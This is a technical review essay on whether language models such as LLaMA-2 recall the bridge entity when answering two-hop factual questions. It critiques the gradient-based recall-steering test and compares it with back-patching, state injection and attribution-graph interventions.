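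If the two-hop prompt favours Katherine and the model switches to Lula after steering, sharpening alone can't be the cause, because it would only make Katherine more likely. Later work does report changed answers. Biran and colleagues, for example, corrected up to 66 percent of wrong answers by copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer. Measuring such a rate for recall steering would require steps large enough to change the top answer, and Yang and colleagues looked only at the direction in which the score starts to move.

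## The gradient test and its results

Yang and colleagues tested whether the consistency score rises when the recall score does. Neither score is a function of the other, so they couldn't differentiate one with respect to the other. But both depend on the hidden state at the end of the descriptive mention, so the team applied recall steering to that state and checked whether the consistency score began to rise or fall.

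For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and a chosen layer $l$, the test has five steps:

1. Run the one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and save its output distribution.
2. Run the two-hop prompt and take the hidden state $x^l$ at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'".
3. Calculate the gradient of the recall score there, which gives the direction towards "Stevie".
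4. Add $\alpha$ times this gradient to the hidden state, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new output with the saved one. Each value of $\alpha$ gives one consistency score, so the score is now a function of $\alpha$.
5. Take the slope of that function at $\alpha = 0$ and record only whether it is positive or negative.

The positive-effect share for a layer is the fraction of all 45,595 prompts with a positive slope at that layer. Yang and colleagues calculate it for every layer except the last, where they set it to 50 percent because no attention follows and steering can't affect the answer. They number layers from 0, so layer 30 is the last one where steering can affect the answer in the 32-layer 7B model.

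### The slope as an inner product

Write $r$ for the gradient of the recall score and $c$ for the gradient of the consistency score, both taken at $x^l$. As $\alpha$ grows, the hidden state moves along $r$, and $c$ gives the change in consistency per unit of movement in each coordinate. By the chain rule, the slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathrm{CnstScore}(x^l + \alpha r)\Big|_{\alpha=0} = c \cdot r$$

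This is the inner product of the two gradients, the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. It is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees.

For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, with $r = (3, 1)$ and $c = (1, -2)$, the slope would be $3 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2) = 1$, and the prompt would count as positive. A step with $\alpha = 0.01$ would move the hidden state by $(0.03, 0.01)$. The change in the first coordinate would add 0.03 to the consistency score and the change in the second would subtract 0.02, for a gain of about 0.01. If $c$ were $(1, -4)$ instead, the slope would be −1 and the prompt would count as negative.

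Real hidden states are much larger, with 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-2 7B. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, typically within about one degree of a right angle. A small component shared by the two gradients can therefore determine the sign of their dot product.

### What a positive sign can hide

The positive-effect share counts signs, so it gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. Suppose five prompts have slopes of 0.1, 0.5, 1, −3 and −5. The share is 60 percent, but the average slope is −1.28, so steering lowers the score on average. Yang and colleagues report how often the score rises, but not by how much. There is good reason to use the sign, because the consistency score isn't comparable between questions and the length of the recall gradient varies between prompts and layers, so a few extreme cases could dominate an average.

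The slope also describes only the beginning of the path. If the consistency score along the path were $-0.9 + 0.2\alpha - \alpha^2$, the slope at zero would be positive, but the score would peak at $\alpha = 0.1$ after a gain of only 0.01, and beyond $\alpha = 0.2$ it would be lower than at the start. A positive slope therefore doesn't mean that some larger step would change the model's answer from Katherine to Lula. A negative slope doesn't rule out such a change either, because a score that falls at first may rise later.

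If the two-hop output already matches the one-hop output exactly, the gradient's sign depends only on whether steering sharpens the output distribution. The test can therefore count a prompt as a failure even if the model identified Stevie Wonder and looked up his mother.

The inner product is also symmetric ($c \cdot r = r \cdot c$), so if a small step towards "Stevie" raises consistency, a small step in the direction that most improves consistency also raises the recall score for "Stevie". Steering is an intervention, so a positive slope does show that moving the hidden state along $r$ brings the answers closer together. It doesn't show which part of that movement is responsible.

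Suppose that in the two-number example the first coordinate stands for "a famous musician" and the second for "Stevie Wonder rather than Michael Jackson". With $r = (3, 1)$ and $c = (1, -2)$, the score rises only because the hidden state becomes more musician-like. The shift toward Stevie Wonder over Michael Jackson lowers the score, yet the test still counts the prompt as evidence that the model uses Stevie Wonder.

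### Where the 50 percent baseline comes from

If the two gradients were unrelated, positive and negative slopes should be equally common. Yang and colleagues checked this by running the test on LLaMA-2 7B with random weights, which has learned nothing about songs, singers or mothers. They report that the result confirms 50 percent as the chance level.

Running the test on a model with random weights rules out a bias in the procedure itself, such as a formula that favours positive slopes whatever the model, but not a bias that comes from training. A random model has no direction for "musician" or "this sentence is about a person" that the two gradients could share. In a trained model, steering towards almost any singer might raise the consistency score in more than half of the prompts, and the random model can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

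Sampling error is a minor concern for the dataset as a whole. If the 45,595 prompts were independent, the standard error of a share near 50 percent would be about 0.23 percentage points, so even 51 percent would be statistically significant. The prompts aren't independent, since thousands of them share a template, but the shares Yang and colleagues found are so far above 50 percent that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

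### Results for the three models

In LLaMA-2 7B, the share is above 50 percent by a statistically significant margin in the middle and late layers, and it peaks at 64 percent. It peaks at 65 percent in the 13B model and 61 percent in the 70B model. The table lists these peaks alongside those for the first hop (recall of the bridge entity) and for both hops together, with the layer of each peak in brackets.

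| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hop: steering recall raises consistency | 64% (30) | 65% (14) | 61% (40) |
| First hop, entity substitution | 71% (31) | 72% (39) | 78% (79) |
| First hop, relation substitution | 63% (20) | 64% (36) | 76% (75) |
| Both hops, entity substitution | 46% (30) | 43% (35) | 45% (73) |
| Both hops, relation substitution | 38% (30) | 37% (35) | 43% (74) |

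The second-hop peaks are similar in height but occur at very different layers. In the 7B model the peak is at the last layer where steering can have any effect, while in the 13B model it is about a third of the way up and in the 70B model about halfway. These locations don't depend much on the consistency score, since the peaks came at layers 30, 13 and 40 when the test used the true answer's log probability instead.

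First-hop recall becomes more frequent as the models grow, peaking at 71, 72 and 78 percent under entity substitution, but the second-hop share does not increase. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a limit of current architectures or training. They connect it with earlier work by Ofir Press and colleagues, who found that as models grow, they improve faster on single facts than on questions that combine them.

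The comparison between sizes is imperfect because the team ran the 7B and 13B models in full numerical precision but the 70B model in half precision, which rounds every number more coarsely. Rounding can flip the sign of a slope close to zero, and random flips pull the share towards 50 percent. It is unknown whether this explains any of the 70B model's lower peak, but it is a reason not to read much into a difference of three or four points. The share also measures only how often steering helps, not by how much, so a larger model could combine facts much better without the share rising.

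### Large differences between types of question

The results behind the averages vary widely across the 52 fact composition types. The peak is above 80 percent for 10 types in the 7B model, 7 in the 13B model and 5 in the 70B model. Other types show weak or almost no evidence that the model uses the bridge entity.

Only two types have peaks above 80 percent in all three models. The peaks are 86, 81 and 82 percent for "founder of person's undergraduate university" and 84, 89 and 82 percent for "president of anthem's country". One prompt of the anthem type, for example, is about the president of the country whose national anthem is "Azat u ankakh Artsakh". This type has just 38 prompts, so its peaks correspond to 32, 34 and 31 positive slopes.

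Picking the best layer for each type inflates these numbers somewhat, especially for small types. The smallest type has 31 prompts. If the sign of each slope were a coin toss, this type would have about a 0.04 percent chance of a share above 80 percent at a given layer, and at most a 3.5 percent chance at one or more of the 70B model's 79 usable layers. Luck could explain an occasional small type above the threshold, but not 10 of the 52 types in the 7B model.

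The university type has 1,122 prompts, so luck is an even less plausible explanation. But the first-token problem affects this type. In the dataset's sample prompt, about the university that John Tien attended, the bridge entity is the United States Military Academy, so the test steers towards "United". A positive slope for that prompt may not depend on which university the model recalls.

### Both hops together

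Yang and colleagues also counted how often both hops succeed on the same prompt at the same layer. The first hop succeeds if the recall score for Stevie Wonder is higher on the original prompt than on one changed so that it no longer describes him. The change is either an entity substitution, which replaces the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'"), or a relation substitution, which changes the song's link to the person ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The second hop succeeds if recall steering raises the consistency score on the original prompt.

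There are four possible outcomes: both hops succeed, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If each hop were an independent coin toss, each outcome would occur 25 percent of the time. In the 7B model, the share of prompts where both hops succeed peaks at 46 percent with entity substitution and 38 percent with relation substitution. In the 70B model, it reaches 43 percent with relation substitution. In the later layers of the 7B model, at least one hop succeeds in more than 80 percent of cases, but chance alone would give 75 percent.

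The 25 percent baseline is also too low for judging whether success on one hop is related to success on the other. Each hop succeeds more than half the time, so both will often succeed on the same prompt even if they are unrelated. At layer 30 of the 7B model, the second hop succeeds on 64 percent of prompts. The first-hop share with entity substitution peaks one layer later at 71 percent. If it is close to that value at layer 30, two independent hops would both succeed on about 45 percent of prompts, and the observed figure is 46. The joint result therefore gives no clear sign that steering works better on prompts where the description has made the model recall the singer.

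By the same reasoning, better recall alone could produce the increase with model size under relation substitution, from 38 percent in the 7B model to 43 percent in the 70B model. The first-hop peak rises from 63 to 76 percent over the same range, while the second-hop peak falls slightly.

For individual types, Yang and colleagues call the evidence for both hops relatively strong when the joint share exceeds 64 percent (80 percent squared). With entity substitution, 7 types pass this threshold in the 7B model, 3 in the 13B model and 12 in the 70B model. With relation substitution, the counts are 3, 3 and 9. The count of 12 is the basis for the claim in the paper's introduction that up to 23 percent of types show latent reasoning "in more than 80% of the cases". That wording is too strong, because a type passed if more than 64 percent of its prompts succeeded at both hops.

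One type passes in all three models with both substitutions, with joint peaks between 66 and 82 percent. The paper calls it "anthem of capital's country", but this label is probably a mistake. The paper's example describes the country by its president, Lazarus Chakwera, and belongs to a different type in the dataset's table. That type has 50 prompts, so its peaks would have to be multiples of two percentage points, and all six reported peaks are.

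### The missing wrong-entity control

Yang and colleagues did not test steering towards the wrong entity. The obvious control would push the hidden state towards "Michael" and keep everything else the same, including the comparison with "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If this raised the consistency score about as often as steering towards "Stevie", the result would reflect something that singers have in common. If it raised the score in half of the prompts or fewer, the result would depend on which singer the steering targeted.

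Entity substitution, the comma test and the random model don't provide the missing control. Entity substitution changes the prompt to test recall and involves no steering, the comma test steers only towards the correct name, and the random model contains no information about any singer. Shi's later experiment with whole hidden states included such a control, and only the correct entity's state raised accuracy.

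The two-number example shows how the control would work. The recall gradient for "Stevie" is still $(3, 1)$. Suppose the one for "Michael" is $(3, -1)$, with the same musician component and the opposite identity component. With $c = (1, -2)$, steering towards "Stevie" gives a slope of 1 and steering towards "Michael" gives a slope of 5. Both count as positive, but steering towards the wrong singer helps more than steering towards the right one.

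Subtracting one gradient from the other isolates the difference between the names. Each gradient contains the output vector of its own token, minus the same weighted average over all tokens, so the average cancels:

$$\nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}^l(\text{Stevie}) - \nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}^l(\text{Michael}) = J^\top\big(w_{\text{Stevie}} - w_{\text{Michael}}\big)$$

Here $J$ is again the derivative of the normalisation. A step in this direction raises the probability of "Stevie" relative to "Michael" under the logit lens. The direction leaves out the push away from the tokens the lens currently ranks highly, and any general "musician" component that the two output vectors share. Taking the inner product of this difference with $c$ would test whether the consistency score responds to the choice between the two singers.

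The control would have needed little extra work. For each prompt, the first-hop test already picks another song at random from the same type, so the singer of that song could have served as the wrong entity. The two entities' names would have to start with different tokens, or their recall gradients would be identical. The entities would also need different answers. For example, one prompt in the dataset asks where the developer of the game *Strider* is listed. The bridge entity is Capcom, which trades on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Steering towards Nintendo could improve the answer because Nintendo is also listed in Tokyo. Questions about mothers and fathers suit the control better than questions about countries, where many entities share an answer.

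Without this control, it is unknown how much of the excess over 50 percent depends on the particular bridge entity. The excess is still evidence that steering towards the bridge entity's first token tends to help.

### Later versions and newer models

The main figures did not change between Yang and colleagues' first version, from February 2024, and a revision from May 2025. The revision adds the test with the true answer's probability and the comparison between facts the models know and facts they don't. They published the paper in August 2024 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and that version's abstract contains the same claims.

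Models have become much better at two-hop questions since LLaMA-2. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent on a test where GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent. Combining facts from memory is still hard for some current models. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning turned off. They answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions correctly from memory, although they had memorized every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94 percent of questions correctly on chains of up to three facts. These accuracy scores don't show how the models reach their answers.

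No published study appears to have repeated the gradient test on newer models. The closest is *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses TwoHopFact and both scores on Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. It studies quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Its main results compare the scores of compressed and uncompressed models layer by layer, and don't include how often steering recall raises consistency.

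Wang and colleagues found that compression harmed the first hop most, by up to 30 percent, while the second hop lost about 4 percent on average. Two-hop answers declined along with the models' ability to predict the bridge entity, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This fits the answer depending on the bridge entity, but compression alters the whole network at once, so a common cause could also produce the correlation. Wang and colleagues left out larger models because the gradient calculations needed more GPU memory than they had.

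## Why the effect depends on the layer

In LLaMA-2 7B, the positive-effect share peaks at layer 30, where the model has almost no layers left for looking up a second fact. Only the attention in layer 31 can carry the steering's effect from the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to the word "is", where the model computes its answer.

At layer 31, every slope is exactly zero. Counting only positive slopes would give 0 percent, which would suggest that steering never helps and might always do harm, so Yang and colleagues set the value to 50 percent by hand. The drop from 64 to 50 percent at the end of their graph comes from that choice rather than from a measurement.

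### How a tiny effect can give a high share

The share depends only on the sign of each change, so a step at layer 30 that raises Lula's probability from 20 to 20.01 percent counts as much as a step at layer 15 that raises it from 20 to 40 percent. The signs may also be more uniform at layer 30 because the path to the output is short. A change there passes through only one more layer, while a change at layer 10 passes through 21, which can weaken, cancel or reverse it. If layer 31 responds similarly to the steered state for most prompts, even a very slight benefit produces a high share.

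Part of the benefit could come from copying the name. The one-hop prompt contains "Stevie Wonder", and a model may give some probability to repeating a name it has just read. If layer 31 copies a little of "Stevie" to the last position, the two-hop output could become more like the one-hop output even if the model doesn't look up his mother.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) describes a related process in the same model. The paper traces which layers and positions contributed to the final logits on prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". On 568 prompts about people, the model gave the right answer (here Leopold) 52 percent of the time and the bridge entity (Maria) 42 percent of the time. When it wrongly gave the bridge entity, it had drawn more heavily on the late-layer state at "mother", where it was ready to output "Maria". It drew on that state at layer 28, which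 left only layers 28 to 31 to connect Maria with her husband. Drawing on that state raised the probability of the right answer, but it raised the probability of "Maria" more.

Recall steering at layer 30 may likewise boost Lula slightly and "Stevie" more. Yang and colleagues do not report the size of the slopes or which tokens gained, so their results are not enough to confirm this.

The 13B model's peak is easier to explain than the 7B model's. Biran and colleagues looked for the first layer at which critical information from the first hop moves to the last position. In prompts the models answered correctly, that layer was on average 13 in LLaMA-2 7B and 15 in LLaMA-2 13B. The 13B share peaks at layer 14, close to that model's average, but the 7B share peaks 17 layers after its average.

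### The timing account

A language model runs each of its layers once per token, in order. It has to identify who sang "Superstition" before it can look up his mother, so the layers that hold the second fact must come after those that hold the first. If the model identifies Stevie Wonder only in layer 20 but stores the names of musicians' mothers in layers 8 to 15, it identifies him too late to look up his mother in those layers.

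A model could get around this by storing facts twice. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) points out that a model can't go back and reuse the same lookup, so it may need a second copy of the facts in later layers. By the paper's formulas, a table of 10 relations for each of 1,000 people takes about 100,000 bits. Two copies take about 200,000 bits, far fewer than the million needed to memorise every two-hop answer separately.

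Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to measure the layer at which each entity first became decodable, and found some evidence for the timing account. The table shows the average layer for the bridge entity at the end of the first hop and for the answer at the last position.

| Model | Bridge entity, correct answers | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
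| LLaMA-2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The answer appears after the bridge entity in every model. The account predicts that the bridge entity will appear later in failures than in successes. It does in four of the six models, although the difference in LLaMA-2 7B is only 0.2 layers.

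In 2024, Biran and colleagues tested the account with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer of a failed prompt, then ran the same prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between again. For 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the right answers could be due to chance. The success rates include no comparison with states from other prompts.

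Serval (2026) added that comparison in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, testing the 36-layer model SmolLM3-3B on two-step questions about days of the week. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. In the first run, copying from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7 percent accuracy, compared with 29.0 percent when the copied state came from a prompt with a different answer. Copying from layer 19 to layer 10 had the larger advantage in the second run (40.0 against 31.2 percent) but no clear advantage in the third. Serval concludes that back-patching effects of this size are not a reliable sign of where a model computes the second hop. This casts doubt on back-patching as a way to locate the lookup, but it does not refute the timing account.

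Other studies support parts of the account. Yu and colleagues let lower layers use hidden states from higher ones, which improved the accuracy of four models on five reasoning datasets. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that processing in the early layers matters most for recalling facts in models that answer questions about images. If such a model recognises an entity only in a later layer, the early layers could not use it to recall facts.

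But putting the facts in the right order is not enough. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* describes an attempt to enforce this order in Llama 3 8B with invented facts. The researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first fact of each pair and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, then trained the whole model on two-hop examples. It still performed close to chance on new two-hop questions. If order were the only obstacle, even randomly placed facts should work about half the time. The same models could often combine an invented fact with one from their original training, so something about newly taught facts must also interfere.

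The bridge entity may not become decodable before the answer in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that for four-hop questions in Llama-3-8B, the answer became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity still came first, at layer 4.6, and the answer followed at layer 10.1.

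### Ready to name an entity or ready to use it

The form in which the bridge entity appears may matter as much as when it appears. After "'Superstition' was sung by", a model is about to output "Stevie", so the logit lens should give that token a high probability. After "The mother of Stevie Wonder", the model has just processed the name and the next word is "is", so "Stevie" may get a low probability even though later layers can use this state to find his mother.

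Shi describes this as the difference between making a word a likely output and representing an entity in a form later layers can use. The recall score measures how strongly the hidden state favors the word as an output. It doesn't directly measure whether later layers can use that state as a representation of Stevie Wonder.

Shi applied the logit lens to 1,302 facts about authors that Qwen2.5-7B had learned. At the end of phrases such as "*Emma* was written by", the author ranked among the top ten tokens 78 percent of the time. At the end of the description in prompts such as "The person who wrote *Emma* died in", the author ranked that high at most 0.1 percent of the time at any layer from 8 to 26. The model still answered 27 percent of 758 two-hop questions correctly. Replacing the hidden state at layer 8 with the model's state after processing the author's name raised this to 39 percent.

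*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a related split among features, which are directions that an automated method extracts from hidden states. Steering with features that respond strongly to the input but have little influence on the output had no visible effect on the generated text. A direction that is good for recognising a concept may therefore be poor for producing it, and the reverse could also be true.

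### Where later layers use the bridge entity

To find the layers that matter, Shi injected the bridge entity into two-hop prompts from MQuAKE, a public set of multi-hop questions. As with the retrained models, Shi took the state from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan" and used it to replace the state at the end of the phrase describing Japan. These models had no extra training, and the questions concerned facts from their original training.

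| Model | Accuracy with description only | With best injection | With entity named | Layers where injection works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

Accuracy was low even with the entity named, partly because Shi did not remove questions whose second fact the model might not have learned. Injection still achieved roughly 60 to 90 percent of the accuracy from naming the entity, but its benefit faded at late layers. In a separate test, Shi taught Qwen3-4B a made-up relation about people's holiday destinations. Injection at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy on the second hop from 10 to 80 percent, while injection from layer 24 onwards reached at most 17 percent.

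The late failures have two possible causes. Later positions may already have used information from the original state, or the inserted state may be less useful, because a late-layer state after "This is about Japan" mostly serves to predict the next word. Another experiment avoids the second problem by inserting nothing. Shi took two-hop questions that the models answered correctly and, from a chosen layer onwards, stopped all later positions from attending to the end of the description.

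In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking attention from layer 22 onwards kept 86 percent of the correct answers, and blocking it from layer 24 kept 99 percent. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers like LLaMA-2 7B, blocking it from layer 18 kept 95 percent. If LLaMA-2 7B works similarly, it has mostly finished using the singer about 12 layers before the steering effect peaks. This is another reason to think the high share at layer 30 reflects small changes to an answer that is already mostly in place.

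Blocking attention from early layers removed only 40 to 48 percent of the correct answers. The model must have produced the rest through other positions or without the bridge entity, so intervening at this position alone cannot reveal every way the model reaches the correct answer.

In the retrained models, only the correct entity's state repaired the two-hop answers. Accuracy after the repair was about 55 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, 35–45 percent in Llama-3-8B and 45–51 percent in Qwen3-8B.

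Shi also tried the reverse intervention on other copies, which were trained to represent the new entity as the original model does after reading that entity's name. Putting the old entity's state back into these copies lowered accuracy from 51–53 percent to 12–31 percent. The two interventions show that the identity of the entity at this position affects the answer.

### Does recall steering miss real use?

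If later layers need the entity but recall steering mostly supplies the word for it, the positive-effect share may understate how often a model uses the bridge entity. The evidence for this argument's three premises is uneven.

Recall steering mainly pushes towards the word "Stevie". Its gradient consists largely of the output vector for that token, and adding this vector raises the token's logit. The comma test confirmed that steering makes the model more likely to output the name.

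The explanation also assumes that later layers respond poorly to that push. One target in Shi's training experiments was the output vector of the new entity's name, which is close to the direction of recall steering. It gave 22 to 23 percent accuracy on two-hop questions, little better than the 15 to 23 percent from an unrelated entity's state. The state after reading the name gave 62 to 71 percent.

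But a state that prepares the model to output a name can also contain information that later layers need. Shi took such a state from a prompt in which the model was about to repeat a name, which it did at least 99 percent of the time. Using this state as the target gave 49 to 67 percent accuracy. On a benchmark that links fictional people to real entities, training towards the word raised accuracy from 11 to 20 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 17 to 22 percent in Llama-3-8B. The reading state gave 41 and 49 percent, respectively. The study of Anthropic's Claude models also found that directions tied to words can change answers. Pushing towards the word therefore seems to help supply the entity, but only weakly.

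The last premise is that the gradient test can miss such a weak supply. Take a hidden state with two numbers, the first for readiness to output "Stevie" and the second for the entity that later layers use. Let the recall gradient be $r = (3, 0.1)$ and the consistency gradient be $c = (-0.1, 2)$. The answer depends mostly on the entity, but the slope is

$$c \cdot r = -0.1 \times 3 + 2 \times 0.1 = -0.1$$

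The large push towards the word has a slightly harmful side effect that outweighs the benefit of the small push towards the entity, so the test counts the prompt as negative even though the model uses Stevie Wonder.

The same geometry can produce the opposite error. If $c = (0.1, 0)$, the slope is 0.3 and the prompt counts as positive, even though the answer does not depend on the entity. This is a particular risk at layer 30, where the model can copy the name but has few layers left in which to use it. So recall steering may understate the model's use of the entity in early and middle layers and overstate it near the output. Yang and colleagues also suggested that their results might be a lower bound, but their reason was that they tested one route and changed one layer at a time.

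Shi's exact numbers may not transfer to the original experiment, because Shi didn't test LLaMA-2 and the layers that mattered differed between the three main models. Another reason for caution is that much of the evidence on training targets comes from newly taught facts, which models may store differently from facts they learned originally. The injection and attention-blocking experiments on MQuAKE do not have this problem.

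A more serious problem is that a whole hidden state contains more than the entity's identity, so the effect of copying one can be misleading. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that Pythia-410M failed to produce facts in a list format after learning them as statements. Copying a hidden state from the statement of the same fact into the list prompt at layer 2 raised exact answers from 0 to 96 percent. A state from a different fact worked almost exactly as well, so the copied state probably supplied a cue for how to answer rather than the fact itself.

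Shi's wrong-entity controls make that explanation unlikely for the repairs, because a general cue should have worked with any entity. The controls don't rule out that the inserted state already contains part of the answer. Yu and colleagues found that the hidden state at Mozart's name holds information about both his mother and his father before the model reaches the word that specifies which parent to name. Similarly, the state after reading "Stevie Wonder" may already contain "Lula", and inserting it would then leave less of the lookup for the later layers to do.

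A more direct test would steer LLaMA-2 7B along the difference between its states for "This is about Stevie Wonder" and "This is about Michael Jackson", then compare the slopes with those from recall steering at every layer. If recall steering fails to detect some of the model's real use of the bridge entity, the new direction should raise the share in the early and middle layers. At layer 30, it should have little or no advantage over recall steering.

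## Amplifying or replacing the bridge entity outright

Recall steering uses a tiny step and measures only which way the answer starts to move. Other researchers have intervened much more forcefully, some by strengthening the bridge entity inside the model and others by replacing it with a different one.

Strengthening the bridge entity tests whether a stronger signal makes the correct answer more likely. If a stronger "Stevie Wonder" raises Lula's probability from 20 to 40 percent, the later layers respond to something in the added signal. That could be the singer's identity or something more general, such as the fact that the sentence is about a musician. Removing the entity tests whether the model was relying on it without the intervention.

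Replacing the bridge entity tests whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a researcher leaves "Superstition" in the prompt but replaces Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson inside the model. A model that looks up the singer's mother should then answer Katherine instead of Lula. Both men are musicians, so general information about musicians can't explain that answer, and random damage to the network is unlikely to produce it. If the model still answers Lula, the result is ambiguous without a positive control.

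### Memory injection in GPT-2

An early attempt at strengthening came from Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*. They took prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of" and added the missing name, "The Great Barrier Reef", to the output of one attention layer. To turn the name into a vector, they summed the output vectors of its tokens:

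$$\hat{a}^l = a^l + \tau \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{name}} w_t$$

Here $a^l$ is the attention output at layer $l$ and $\tau$ is the strength. The recall gradient is also built mainly from an output vector, but memory injection uses the whole name and doesn't push away from the tokens the logit lens currently favours. Its formula also doesn't restrict the addition to the end of the descriptive mention.

The team tried injecting at every layer, with strengths from 1 to 15, in two sizes of GPT-2. They used 106 handwritten pairs of prompts and 1,000 generated from a database. The table shows the average probability of the right answer before injection and the average relative gain at the best setting.

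| Model and prompts | Two-hop prompt | One-hop prompt | Gain from injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 8.7% | 15.7% | 45% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 15.7% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.086% | 0.07% | 424% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.2% | 0.23% | 204% |

The largest gain, 424 percent, would raise the answer's probability from 0.086 percent to only about 0.45 percent, so the model would still almost never produce the answer. This is also more than the model gains from having the name in the prompt, since GPT-2 Small does slightly worse on the generated one-hop prompts than on the two-hop ones. The injection must therefore do something other than replace the name, perhaps by making words that often appear near it more likely. On the handwritten prompts, the gains are closer to those from naming the entity. These comparisons are rough, because the team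 averaged the relative gains of individual prompts after leaving out outliers.

As a control, Sakarvadia and colleagues injected common words at the same settings. On the handwritten prompts, this lowered the answer's probability by 4 to 10 percent on average. On the generated prompts, it raised the probability in GPT-2 Large by 4 to 18 percent, far less than the right name did. The content of the injection clearly matters, but a word such as "apple" is a weak comparison. Injecting the name of another reef would have better tested whether the model used the identity of this one.

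*Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024), a follow-up thesis, compared three ways of encoding the name in seven models. At the best settings, output vectors gave an average gain of 182 percent, and the vectors the model uses for input tokens gave 228 percent. Running the name through the model's own layers up to the injection point and adding the resulting hidden state gave 882 percent. This fits Shi's later finding that a model's state after reading a name is more useful for the second hop than the name's output vector. But these are also relative gains, and a state computed from "The Great Barrier Reef" may already contain "Australia".

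### Doubling and removing the middle step

Memory injection supplies an entity from outside, so it can't show whether the model was using its own representation of that entity. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead changed the strength of representations already in the model. They split the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into features. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to the prediction. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, then described the features and grouped those with similar meanings.

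The researchers ran this on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. In a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the bridge entity is Texas. The procedure found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 cases. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found such features in two. This is stronger evidence than decoding, because each graph kept only the 40 to 80 or so features with the most influence on the output.

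Patel and colleagues then set the group's activity to zero or doubled it. Zeroing it lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling it raised that probability, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong. Even in the failures, therefore, the model's own recall of the state or country was already making the right capital more likely, but another answer was still more probable.

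They plot the change for each prompt but don't give an average, so it is hard to tell how much the answer depends on these features. The test also never compares the effect of one entity with that of another. Doubling the "Texas" features might favour Austin just because Austin is in Texas, without the model looking up a capital.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

The Dallas question comes from earlier work at Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

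Dallas was still in the prompt, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. The graph did contain such a link, which bypassed Texas. Because the model had two routes to Austin, removing Texas alone might have hidden the model's use of the state, but replacing Texas revealed it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers tested exchanges on a larger set of questions with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it, the lens measures how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's final hidden states, at the same position and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian, which gives the lens its name. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 ordinary texts:

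$$A_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^l_t}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is a position where the model may respond to it. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $A_l$ and apply the usual output step:

$$p^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_l\,x^l)\,W_U\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $A_l$ leaves the state unchanged. It shows what the model would output now if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens shows which words the state makes more likely now or later, averaged over many contexts.

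In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word after "webs" is "is", so a direction that makes the model output "spider" immediately would be little use. A direction that lets the model mention spiders several words later could still be useful, and the Jacobian lens includes that effect. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to how one prompt uses the direction.

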